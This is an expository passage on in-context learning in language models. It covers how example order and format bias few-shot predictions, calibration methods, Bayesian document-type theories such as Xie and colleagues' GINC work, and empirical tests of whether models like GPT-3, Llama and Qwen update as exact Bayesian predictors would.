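Calibration doesn't remove all the effect of example order. Lu and colleagues applied contextual calibration to the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and found that average accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely from order to order. This variation may remain because "N/A" gives a poor estimate of the lean for some orders. In the earlier example with two bell curves, if the cut-off were wrong by three standard deviations and the estimate corrected only two, accuracy would stay nine points below its best, and the gap would look like an effect of order.

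Another possibility is that some orders make the model worse at telling the classes apart, and changing the cut-off would not fix this. Zhou and colleagues' results favour the first explanation, at least for PaLM 2 on RTE, where order made little difference after batch calibration. They tested the effect of order only on that task and with a different model, so the question is still open for GPT-2.

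The model's bias toward certain labels may also vary from one test input to the next. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a single estimate for the whole prompt misses this variation, and that estimating the bias separately for every input takes a lot of computation. The attention heads described earlier could cause the variation, because different inputs match different examples.

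A shifted cut-off is no help either when a model ranks the inputs the wrong way round. Gundem and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is right only 30% of the time on two classes. Moving the cut-off can't raise its accuracy above about 50%, but reversing its answers would give 70%. Their own method therefore fits both a slope and a shift:

corrected log-odds = w × (model's log-odds) + b.

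A negative w reverses the ranking. The method fits w and b without extra data by leaving some examples out of the prompt and having the model label them using the rest. On a task with five grades of sentiment, an instruction-tuned Qwen model with eight examples scored 44% with this method, compared with 25% with the older calibration methods.

Calibration is also hard to apply when the answer isn't one of a few short labels. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models favour some labels because of their length, and it adapts contextual calibration to labels made of several tokens. For free text, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token of each answer. With four examples, this raised the smallest GPT-3's accuracy at extracting a departure day from 75.0% to 83.4%, but its accuracy at completing facts only from 35.8% to 37.4%. *Self-Improving In-Context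 Learning* (2026) points out that tasks such as removing duplicates from a list or converting text to another format have no fixed set of labels to calibrate.

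## Would a perfect guesser of document types show the same sensitivities?

A perfect predictor of text would share some of GPT-3's sensitivities, but probably in a weaker form. It would lean towards the most frequent label in the prompt, and sometimes towards the last one, because real documents contain uneven label counts and runs of the same label. If it read film reviews well, this bias would change its answers mainly on ambiguous reviews, which would probably not be enough to explain a fall in accuracy from 93% to 54%.

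### A mixture of document types

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a simplified account of training text, in which a writer picks a document type at random and produces the whole document from it. The paper calls this type a concept. According to a Stanford AI Lab post on the theory, a concept covers a document's layout as well as its subject and vocabulary. A page of frequently asked questions, for example, alternates between questions and answers throughout. A model can't see the type, so it has to infer it from the text so far.

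The paper's example prompt has three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". Short biographies usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Once the first two lines suggest this type of text, "Polish" is a likely continuation, even if the training text contained no lists like this one.

Each type is a hidden Markov model, which produces text by moving through a series of unseen states. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state, and each state outputs a token. In a biography the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". Another type might have the same states but usually go from a name straight to an occupation. The model's probability for an answer is

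p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | type, prompt) × p(type | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the types. This is the posterior predictive, the same calculation as the forecast of a late train. The theory assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, so any sensitivity it predicts comes from the text and not from a flaw in the model.

A few examples can make one document type much more likely than the others. Suppose biographies and staff records start out equally likely, and each example is ten times as probable in a biography as in a staff record. The odds in favour of a biography are 10 to 1 after one example and 10,000 to 1 after four. The model's prediction is then almost the same as if the document were certain to be a biography.

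### When the examples outweigh the joins

That calculation left out the jumps between examples. In a real biography, an occupation such as "physicist" would normally follow "German", and a jump to "Mahatma Gandhi" would be very odd, so each jump is evidence against biographies. If a jump is three times less probable in a biography than in a staff record, each example multiplies the odds for biographies by only 10/3, and four examples give about 120 to 1. If it is 20 times less probable, the odds halve with every example, so a longer prompt raises the probability the model gives to the wrong type.

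Xie and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement, the distinguishability condition. Call the type that the examples come from θ*. For every other type θ, the condition requires that

Σ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim,

where the sum runs over the k tokens of an example. KLⱼ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly the j-th token favours θ* over θ on average, in logarithms. Examples that typically favour the right type tenfold provide ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The left side is thus the signal inside each example, and the right side is the most that unnatural starts and joins could cost. The two error terms are

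ε_start = ln(1/c₈) and ε_delim = 2 ln(c₂/c₁) + ln(c₄/c₃).

Here c₈ is the lowest probability of any starting state under the right type, so ε_start allows for examples that begin where documents rarely begin. The other constants describe the delimiter, the token that separates the examples. Under the right type, the probability of moving to a delimiter is at least c₁, and under the wrong types it is at most c₂. The probability that a document begins with a delimiter is between c₃ and c₄.

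Xie and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for every wrong type, and the right type is among those in the training text, the model's answers become the best possible as the number of examples grows without limit. Inference can still succeed when the condition fails, because the proof uses worst-case error terms at every join.

Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because the signal grows with each token and the errors don't. The team checked this on GPT-3 with LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's missing last word, using only short passages as test inputs. Five short examples gave 69.8% accuracy and five long ones gave 70.7%, although the long ones resembled the test inputs less. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%, and ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The results go in the predicted direction, but the differences are too small to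 be strong evidence.

In this theory, format affects the guess through the delimiter. Suppose an experimenter separates the examples with a row of dashes, which is five times as common in the wrong type of document as in the right one. Each row multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong type by five, and four rows multiply them by 625. Each example must then provide more than ln 5, or 1.6 nats, of evidence for the right type to outweigh this effect. A plain line break shifts the odds much less because it appears in almost every type of document.

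On this account, a misleading delimiter keeps its effect as the prompt gets longer, because it adds evidence each time it separates two examples. That seems to be partly an artefact of the hidden Markov models. Real documents tend to keep one layout throughout, so after one row of dashes, a second is likely in any document type. A predictor that accounted for this would count the layout as evidence roughly once, and the examples would soon outweigh it.

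### An example with labels alone

This example leaves out the reviews and uses only a series of labels, P for positive and N for negative. The series comes from one of two document types, which are equally likely before any labels are seen. In type S, the first label is equally likely to be P or N, and each later label repeats the one before it with probability 0.9, as on a page that groups similar reviews together. In type U, each label is independently P or N with equal probability.

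Under type S, the sequence P P N N consists of a first label, a repeat, a switch and another repeat, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0405. Under type U it is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. The probability of type S is therefore 0.0405/(0.0405 + 0.0625), or 39%. Type S gives N a 90% chance of coming next and type U gives it 50%, so the prediction is

0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.5 = 0.66.

The sequence P N P N has the same four labels and the same last label, but type S would have had to switch labels three times to produce it. The probability of type S therefore falls below 1%, and the chance of another N is 0.50. P P P N has only one switch, so the chance of another N is 0.66 again, and the single N at the end outweighs the three Ps, as it did in GPT-3.

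A test review whose text favours "Positive" by 1.5 to 1 can get either answer, depending on the order of the examples. After P P N N, the odds of P before reading the review are 0.34/0.66, or 0.52. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.78, or a probability of 44%, so the predictor answers "Negative". After P N P N, the same review has a 60% probability of being P, so the predictor answers "Positive". Both answers follow from Bayes' rule and the two document types, so neither is a mistake.

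We can replace S and U with two types that differ only in their share of positive labels, 80% in one and 20% in the other. Within each type, every label is independent of those before it. The probability of P P P N is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 under the mostly positive type and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 under the mostly negative one. The first type is then 94% likely, and the chance of P next is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or 0.76. The position of the N doesn't affect this prediction, because multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same product. The table compares the two pairs of types.

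| Labels in the prompt | Chance of P next, types S and U | Chance of P next, types with 80% or 20% positive |
|---|---|---|
| P P N N | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| P N P N | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P P P N | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| N P P P | 0.66 | 0.76 |

A perfect predictor can therefore have a majority-label bias even if order has no effect on its predictions. It has a recency bias only if, in some document types, one label affects the next. If all four types are equally likely at the start, both biases appear, and the chance that the next label is P is 0.56 after P P P N and 0.71 after N P P P.

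Format can change the answer in the same way. After P P N N, the mostly positive and mostly negative types are equally likely. If the prompt's layout is four times as common in mostly negative documents, the probability of the mostly positive type falls to 20%, and the chance that the next label is P becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. The review that favours "Positive" by 1.5 to 1 then has a 41% chance of being labelled "Positive". With a layout equally common in both types, that chance would be 60%.

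### How large can a justified lean be?

The predicted label for the doubtful review changed because the review itself gave only weak evidence. Most film reviews are much clearer. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the best cut-off gave 94% accuracy. If a perfect predictor classifies reviews that accurately and its log-odds are accurate, the average review must favour its correct label by about 4.8 nats, or more than 100 to 1.

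The lean after P P N N is only 0.65 nats, which would lower this predictor's accuracy on a balanced test from 94% to 93.6%. Even if the predictor assigned all its probability to type S, the lean would be ln 9, or 2.2 nats, and accuracy would still be about 89%. The lean would have to be about 9 nats to lower accuracy to 54%, as the worst order did in GPT-3. Before reading the review, the predictor would have to assign one label roughly 10,000 times the probability of the other.

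Some documents sort all their positive reviews before the negative ones, but four labels are very little evidence for such a strict rule. GPT-3's answers were easier to change because it assigned similar label probabilities to good and bad reviews. In one prompt, a shift of only 0.75 nats caused many negative reviews to be labeled positive. Most of the errors came from the combination of a bias toward one label and a weak ability to tell good reviews from bad ones.

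A perfect predictor might also have reason to give the reviews little weight, because their labels could be unrelated to the text, as in a badly assembled data file. Random labels would match all four reviews one time in 16, so four correctly labelled examples can reduce the odds that the labels are unrelated by a factor of at most 16. Anyone who wants to explain GPT-3's behaviour as exact inference would have to show that documents with unrelated labels are common enough in the training text for this possibility to remain plausible after four examples.

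### When order should make no difference

Data are exchangeable if their joint probability is the same in every order. The labels in the second pair of types are exchangeable, but those in type S are not. Most theories of in-context learning assume something close to exchangeability. According to *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), if the examples are independent once the task is fixed, the best possible predictor depends only on which examples the prompt contains. Averaging any other predictor's output over all orders never makes it worse on average.

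Averaging a model's predictions across example orders can reduce its log loss. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 80% with one order and 40% with another. If the review is positive, the log losses are 0.22 and 0.92, with a mean of 0.57, while the averaged prediction of 60% has a loss of 0.51. If the review is negative, averaging reduces the loss from 1.06 to 0.92. So when the order carries no information, a model that responds to it has a higher log loss than necessary, and log loss is what pretraining minimises.

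*What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) also assumes that the input and output pairs are independent for any given task, though it notes that other structures would allow a weaker assumption. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, allow some dependence. They assume that, within any one document type, two strings s₁ and s₂ separated by a line break satisfy

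c₁ ≤ P(s₁, break) × P(s₂) / P(s₁, break, s₂) ≤ 1/c₁.

If the strings are exactly independent, the ratio is 1, so c₁ can be 1. The lower c₁ is, the more one example may affect the next.

Their results extend the earlier theory to a limited number of examples, nearly any mixture of types and a model that has learned the training distribution imperfectly. The main guarantee requires the best label's probability to exceed every other label's by at least 4(1 − c₁²). Since this difference cannot exceed 1, c₁ must be at least 0.87. For labels from type S, c₁ can be no higher than 0.2, because N has a probability of 0.5 on its own but only 0.1 after a P. The guarantee therefore does not cover the kind of document that gives a perfect predictor a recency bias.

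Ordinary film-review prompts also fall far short of the guarantee's conditions. One step requires the right type to stand out from the others by more than 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)), where c₂ is now a lower limit on the probability of any token. With about 50,000 possible tokens, this limit can't exceed 1/50,000, so the requirement is at least 87 nats. An example like "Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive" could never supply that much. Wies and colleagues prove that enough informative examples identify the task, even when their labels are randomly flipped, but they don't show what happens with four short examples.

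The original theory also limits order effects by assuming that the state behind a delimiter has little influence on how the next example begins. Its main theorem concerns an unlimited number of examples, when the document type is no longer in doubt. The proofs therefore show when order stops mattering but don't predict how much it should matter in a short prompt.

### A simulated language

Xie and colleagues tested their ideas on an artificial language with document types they controlled. Their dataset, GINC, contains 1,000 training documents with about 10 million tokens in total, generated by five hidden Markov models, one for each document type. Each hidden state combines an entity, such as Einstein, with a property, such as nationality. A table of ten entities and ten properties gives the word for each combination, and every cell in one column gives the delimiter. The document types differ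 in which property tends to follow which, but in all of them the entity usually stays the same from one word to the next.

The team trained small language models on these documents and then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Each example was 3 to 10 tokens long, and the last token was the answer. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the training documents all had the same type or when the words followed each other at random. It also failed on prompts from types that were absent from training.

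To test order, the team drew ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set, about as much as in GPT-3. The training text contained no human language, so the effect doesn't depend on anything peculiar to film reviews or English words.

A perfect predictor might show part of this effect. In the training documents, each step has at least a 90% chance of keeping the same entity, but the prompts pick a new entity at random for every example. A predictor trained on the documents will therefore expect the next example to concern the same entity as the last one. With a vocabulary of 50, the average word fills almost two places in the table, so it often doesn't reveal which entity it refers to. The last example can then lead the predictor to favor the wrong entity. The team acknowledges that its prompts may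 break the assumption that limits this kind of influence.

The model in the order test, a four-layer transformer trained on the version with 50 words, was also far from perfect. The next table compares it with three other models on prompts of 64 examples, each ten tokens long. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Validation loss is the average log loss on new documents.

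| Model | Weights (millions) | Validation loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 | 1.50 | 60.2 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 | 1.33 | 81.2 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 | 1.33 | 84.7 |
| LSTM | 28 | 1.35 | 95.8 |

The LSTM answered nearly all of these prompts correctly, so the training text contained enough information to do so. The small transformer got 40% of them wrong even with 64 examples, so most of its errors probably came from imperfect learning. Some of its sensitivity to order may have the same cause. An order test on the LSTM, or on the exact posterior predictive, would show whether it does, but the paper reports one only for the small transformer.

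The table also shows that two models can be almost equally close to a perfect predictor on ordinary documents and still differ widely on few-shot prompts. The 16-layer transformer predicted new documents slightly better than the LSTM did, but it was 11 points less accurate on the prompts. The training loss can be a poor guide to accuracy on prompts because it measures prediction on ordinary documents, which rarely join examples the way a few-shot prompt does.

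On a version of GINC with 12 document types and more predictable transitions, the model was more accurate with no examples than with a few, but its accuracy recovered as the number of examples grew. GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA had also dipped with a single example. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unnatural structure caused the drop.

The distinguishability condition alone doesn't quite explain the dip, because if each example, together with its join, is evidence for the right type, the first one should help too. An error that appears at the first join and then stays about the same size would fit better. For instance, the predictor may spread its probability over several possible starting states for each new example, and this uncertainty would remain while the evidence about the type kept growing.

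### Order effects from imperfect learning

Some errors on a short prompt are unavoidable because the examples fit several tasks, and even the best predictor can only hedge between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats a model's total error as roughly this unavoidable error plus the error from the network's imperfect inference. The second error can make answers depend on the order of the examples even in a task where order carries no information.

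*Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) studies models that estimate a curve from a set of points. Shuffling the points doesn't change the curve, so it shouldn't change the estimate. The paper compares a version that ignores order by design with versions that read the points one after another. The sequential versions were sensitive to order, but only slightly, so imperfect learning doesn't have to produce 40-point swings.

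Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how close small transformers come to exact inference. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of coin tosses in which the chance of heads was either 20% or 80%, as in the second pair of document types above. Its predictions stayed close to the exact ones throughout. Over 256 tosses, it gained 2.293 bits over a model trained on coins of every bias, and exact inference gained 2.290.

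They also tested whether transformers use order only when it helps. They trained one model on ordered sequences and another on shuffled copies, then tested both on ordered sequences. When the tokens were independent, the model trained on ordered sequences did slightly worse, because its predictions allowed for patterns that weren't there. When each token depended on the one before it, order improved predictions once there were enough tokens. In one setting, with 64 tokens of context, order reduced the transformer's loss on the next token by 0.263 bits and the exact predictor's by 0.262.

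Harder structures needed larger models. In one family of sequences, each symbol stood for a pair of hidden values under a code that changed from sequence to sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers lost about 0.14 bits per token compared with a predictor that knew the source, while exact inference lost 0.038. Eight-layer models with more training lost 0.040. This fits the GINC results, where the small transformer did far worse than the larger ones. All of these sequences were artificial, with at most 64 symbols, and as Feder and Urbanke point out, a matching loss doesn't prove that a network computes a posterior internally.

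In one test, they scrambled the symbols of a familiar source, so that the true pattern lay outside everything the model had learned to expect. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's loss was still 2.31 bits per token, compared with 2.30 for exact inference. More context can't help a predictor choose a document type that isn't among its options. A perfect guesser could therefore keep making errors on a prompt that resembles nothing in the training text, however many examples the prompt contains.

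The label patterns offer a way to distinguish inference from a cruder mechanism, attention that favours late positions. Gao and Gao found attention heads that do this whatever the labels are. If the attention score rises evenly by 0.75 nats from the first of four examples to the last, the N labels receive 62% of the attention after P P N N, 56% after P N P N and 35% after P P P N. A perfect predictor choosing between types S and U would give N 66%, 50% and 66%. The two sets of figures differ most after P P P N, where GPT-3 strongly favoured "Negative". Exact inference with types S and U would also favour "Negative" there, but only by 0.65 nats, which would bias a model that classifies reviews well much less than GPT-3 was biased.

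## Do real models pass tests of Bayesian inference?

Language models fail strict tests of Bayesian inference, although some predict coin flips to within a few hundredths of a bit of the best possible prediction. Failing a test doesn't always mean a model isn't doing Bayesian inference, because a perfect predictor would fail some of these tests too. It is harder to explain through Bayesian inference why good example orders differ from model to model, and why correct examples can lower accuracy.

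### A forecast that should not drift

For a Bayesian who treats coin flips as exchangeable, only the numbers of heads and tails matter. Suppose a coin has shown three heads and one tail, and every bias seemed equally likely at the start. The chance of heads on the next flip is then (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. If that flip is heads, the forecast for the following one rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 4/7. The average of these forecasts, weighted by their chances, is

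2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3,

which is the forecast the Bayesian already had. An imagined flip carries no information about the coin, so it can't move the forecast on average.

Statisticians call this the martingale property. For any number of steps k, it requires

p(value at position n + 1 | first n observations) = p(same value at position n + k | first n observations).

Every predictor that treats its data as exchangeable has this property, so a predictor without it can't be doing that kind of Bayesian inference. Passing a test for the property is weaker evidence, because some predictors have it even though the order of the data affects them.

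In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the property to test real models. They gave a model a series of observations, let it write a continuation, and repeated this up to 200 times. One check compared the average value in the first half of the continuations with the average in the second half. Another tested whether neighbouring values were more closely related than distant ones, which shouldn't happen if order is irrelevant. A model failed a check if its result fell outside the range containing 95% of a true Bayesian predictor's results.

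### Coin flips, measurements and patients

The team tested four base models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of GPT-3) and two instruction-tuned ones (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). The coins had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of showing 1. After seeing 50 flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more. The main exceptions were GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. When Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B saw 100 flips and generated 1,000 more, the share of 1s in their output rose steadily.

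The models did worse on numbers drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1. With a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even though the continuations were only half as long as the data. With a mean of 0, they often passed. GPT-3.5 made a different error. Its continuations had a variance of only 0.71, while those of a Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 should have a variance slightly above 1, since uncertainty about the mean adds to the scatter. This task is harder for a language model because each number takes several tokens.

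A third experiment used invented patient records. Patients with a fever had a 70% chance of having a new disease, and the others had a 30% chance. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed, but the team ran this test only on GPT models, so the result is weak evidence about base models.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly a model's uncertainty shrank as it saw more coin flips. A Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin's bias should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n flips. Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came close to this rate, while uncertainty shrank more slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall, and the team suspects that instruction tuning made them less Bayesian. The team concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian inference.

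### What a failed test shows

Small errors can add up over a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each flip, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100. This could explain why models passed on short continuations and failed on long ones. Falck and colleagues expected this problem, so they kept most continuations short and removed outliers. Their best evidence against even approximate inference is therefore that models failed on short continuations of bell-curve data.

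After the team trained the smaller GPT-3 further on coin flips and patient records, the model came closer to passing but still failed some checks. The original model therefore failed at least partly because it had learned this kind of data imperfectly.

The tests also assume that a Bayesian would treat the data as exchangeable. A perfect predictor choosing between the earlier document types S and U doesn't treat them that way, because labels in type S tend to repeat. After P P N N, it gives N a probability of 66% for the next label, 63% for the one after that, and 52% ten labels ahead. Its forecast drifts towards an even chance, so it would fail the martingale test even though it applies Bayes' rule exactly.

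Falck and colleagues' coin-flip prompts state that the flips are independent, which should rule out type S. For a base model, that statement is evidence about the document rather than a command, but the flips provide far more evidence. After 50 flips in which half of the results repeat the one before, the odds against type S are more than 10 billion to one. Expecting a strong tendency to repeat might therefore excuse a failure with four examples, but not with 50 flips. A weak tendency could remain plausible, since 50 flips hardly distinguish a 55% chance of repeating from a 50% chance.

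Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found drift at the start of a continuation instead of the end. They had the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt removed most of the early drift. Kim and colleagues note that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

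Copying could also make such a model look stable. A program that ignores the question and repeats one of the earlier answers at random has the martingale property, since each answer's expected share of the list never changes.

### Do models update by the right amount?

Another kind of test checks Bayes' rule one piece of evidence at a time. When new evidence arrives, the log-odds of one class over another should change by the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is under the first class. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares the actual change with this predicted change in 6,460 cases, using models from five families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. The two were positively correlated in every model, but the log-odds changed less than Bayes' rule requires.

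Updates that are too small would fit the film-review results, where GPT-3 gave good and bad reviews similar label probabilities. But noise could produce part of the apparent shortfall in updating. If the measured probabilities of the evidence contain random error, the fitted slope between expected and actual updates will be too shallow, even for a model that updates correctly on average.

Studies of coin flips disagree about why models depart from Bayes' rule. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) attributes most departures to poor starting beliefs rather than faulty updating. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 100 flips of coins with biases of 25%, 50% or 75%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too close to 0% or 100%. A starting belief can't easily explain the larger models' error, because after 100 flips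 almost any reasonable starting belief should have little effect.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested language-model agents that gather evidence by running experiments. Without a reasoning step, the agents' beliefs differed greatly from the correct Bayesian ones after only a few experiments. Reasoning improved those beliefs. The test measures how well an agent can report and revise a belief when asked, which is a different skill from continuing a document.

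### The price of using one order

If the examples are exchangeable, a predictor whose answer changes with their order is not doing exact Bayesian inference. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept this in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, but argue that we should also ask how much worse the departure makes the predictions. They measure this in log loss because pretraining minimises log loss.

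Let b be the Bayesian prediction, which is the same for every order, and let q_g be the model's prediction with order g. Averaging the model's predictions over all orders gives q̄. Then

average of KL(b‖q_g) over orders = KL(b‖q̄) + J.

Each KL term is the extra log loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones. The first term on the right is the loss that remains after averaging over orders. J is the penalty for using a single order:

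J = Σ b(y) × [ln q̄(y) − average of ln q_g(y) over orders],

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. J can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

Suppose the Bayesian probability of "Positive" is 70%, and the model gives 80% with one order of the examples and 40% with the other. The averaged prediction of 60% has an expected log loss 0.03 bits higher than the Bayesian prediction. Choosing one of the two orders at random instead of averaging adds another 0.12 bits, so order accounts for most of the 0.15-bit total.

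Chlon and colleagues measured the total for instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. The models predicted what came next in a series of random symbols or of number pairs, where the second number in each pair depended on the first with some noise. In the symbol tasks, the team mixed the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, weighted at 1%, to avoid extreme losses. The table gives the extra log loss per prediction in bits.

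| Task | Observations | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols (coin flips) | 256 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Four symbols | 256 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| Number pairs | 4 | 0.774 | 0.745 |
| Number pairs | 16 | 0.473 | 0.385 |
| Number pairs | 100 | 0.131 | 0.160 |

If heads and tails are equally likely, an extra loss of 0.020 bits corresponds to an error of about eight percentage points. A low average extra loss also limits how much the order of examples can change the model's predictions. Chlon and colleagues prove that the squared difference between two orders' predictions, averaged over random pairs of orders, is at most twice the average extra loss in nats. For the 7B model on coin flips, this means that predictions from two orders typically differ by at most about 17 percentage points.

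Even so, order seems to cause most of the remaining loss on coin flips. Averaging over orders left the 7B model only 0.002 bits from the Bayesian prediction, which suggests that about nine tenths of its 0.020-bit loss came from using a single order. This split is rough because the paper computes the two figures in slightly different ways.

On MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, loss was only slightly higher with a single example order than with predictions averaged over several orders. With eight examples, Qwen2.5-7B (apparently the instruction-tuned version) had an average loss of 0.7235 nats for a single order and 0.7212 when the team averaged its probabilities over 16 orders. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could be chance. The averaged predictions were wrong on 359 of the 1,200 questions, and the model was wrong with every order on 319 of those.

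The penalty for using a single order was larger on other tasks. On multiple-choice versions of school mathematics problems, averaging over eight orders reduced the loss by 0.048 nats, about 20 times the reduction on MMLU. When the same 7B model answered questions using collections of documents whose order varied, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token.

### Resetting the positions

A transformer receives each token's position in the text as a number. In an experiment on the base model Qwen2.5-7B, Chlon and colleagues restarted this numbering at the beginning of every example. The numbers still gave the order of tokens within each example, but they no longer showed which example came last. For each of 64 test cases, the researchers used 16 observations in 16 different orders.

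With this change, the variance of the predictions across orders fell about 21-fold, from 0.0051 to 0.00024. If these are variances of a probability, the standard deviation fell from about 7 percentage points to 1.6. A standard deviation of 7 points corresponds to an order penalty of about 0.015 bits when both symbols are about equally likely. This is the study's most direct figure for a base model.

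The reset made the predictions worse overall, raising average loss by 0.020 nats (0.029 bits), roughly twice the order penalty. The model was trained on text with ordinary position numbers, so unfamiliar numbering may have interfered with other parts of the prediction. Removing sensitivity to order after training therefore does not necessarily make a model more Bayesian.

The team repeated the experiment on a task in which the first example had a special meaning, so order mattered. The reset increased the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats, almost as bad as guessing between two answers. This task required the sensitivity to position that is a nuisance with coin flips. A model trained on ordinary text would often need it too, since text in the wrong order rarely makes sense.

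The predictions of small transformers trained only on independent coin flips hardly changed with the order of the flips. The variance across orders was at most about one millionth for the networks with position information, and practically zero for one without it. These networks were built differently from standard language models, so the comparison with Qwen is loose. But it suggests that position information alone needn't cause large order effects. Training on text where order usually matters is a likelier source of the much larger variance in Qwen.

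### Small models trained on known sources

Feder and Urbanke generated all the training data for their October 2026 experiments, so they could compute the perfect prediction, which nobody can do for ordinary text. They also tested whether Bayesian calculations could predict how a trained transformer would respond to new situations.

One experiment tested a task similar to guessing a document type. The team trained transformers on a mixture of three families of sequences without saying which family each sequence came from. A perfect predictor averages the three families' forecasts, weighted by each family's posterior probability. After four tokens, two four-layer transformers were within 0.005 and 0.003 bits of this prediction.

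In another test, each token stood for a pair of hidden values, and each value followed its own rule. After 256 tokens, the team replaced one or both rules without any signal. The Bayesian predictor did not account for possible rule changes, so it kept averaging old and new evidence. Its calculated added loss from changing both rules was 0.345 bits by the end of the sequence, twice that from changing one. The transformer's added loss was 0.350 bits. Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the result is evidence that the model had learned the structure but does not prove Bayesian updating.

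A third test looked at predictions made the first time a token appeared, when the model had not yet seen what tends to follow it. In some sequences, all tokens tended to be followed by the same common tokens, so the model could use what had followed other tokens. An eight-layer transformer did this almost perfectly, staying within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian prediction. In other sequences, what followed one token was unrelated to what followed another, and a transformer trained on these correctly gave all 64 tokens almost equal probability.

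So transformers can learn to infer the type of a sequence and use it almost perfectly. These small networks, with at most 26 million weights, were trained extensively on exactly the kind of sequence in the test. A base model has seen far fewer pages of a few unrelated film reviews with labels than these networks saw of their test sequences. Its errors on such prompts add very little to its average loss on ordinary text, so pretraining does little to correct them.

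### From coin flips to film reviews

A model can predict coin flips well just by counting. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the exact Bayesian probability that the next flip is heads is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). Attention heads that copy all earlier results equally would give nearly the same answer after many flips. So we can't tell from success on coin flips whether a model infers document types or copies labels in proportion to their frequency.

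Chlon and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing the model's predictions with the observed frequencies. After a few flips, the predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the frequencies. They were about as close to the predictions of a rule that adds one to each count, as expected, because that rule is itself Bayesian. The comparison therefore rules out plain counting but not counting with a small correction.

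The number pairs, like film reviews, require the model to read an input and connect it to a label, but in a simpler form. With four pairs, the 7B model's extra loss was about 0.77 bits, nearly 40 times the headline figure of 0.020 bits for coin flips after 256 observations. With 100 pairs, it was still 0.13 bits. The few-shot prompts from 2021 usually had only four examples, so the four-pair figure is a better guide to them than the coin-flip figure.

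GPT-3's accuracy with the worst example order in those experiments puts a lower limit on its log loss. It labeled 54.3% of film reviews correctly and 45.7% incorrectly. When a model chooses the wrong one of two labels, it has given the right one a probability of at most 50%, so its loss on that review is at least one bit. The average loss was therefore at least 0.46 bits per review. In the earlier example with two bell curves, an accurate predictor that is right 94% of the time has an average loss of about 0.22 bits. The loss with the worst order was at least 0.24 bits higher, or 12 times the 0.020 bits for coin flips.

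This limit is for the worst order of one set of examples, so it doesn't give the average penalty for order. Still, a loss this large on a familiar task with clear inputs is a substantial departure from good prediction. Chlon and colleagues' method for measuring order effects also works for film reviews, but their low figures for coin flips and MMLU don't apply there.

### Should two models share their good orders?

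An exact posterior depends only on the training text and the prompt. Two models that had learned the same text perfectly would therefore give identical predictions and do best with the same example orders. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-2 on the same collection of web pages, yet Lu and colleagues found no sign that orders that worked well for one size also tended to work well for others. Sclar and colleagues found that the better of two formats for LLaMA-2-7B was also the better one for LLaMA-2-13B only slightly more often than chance.

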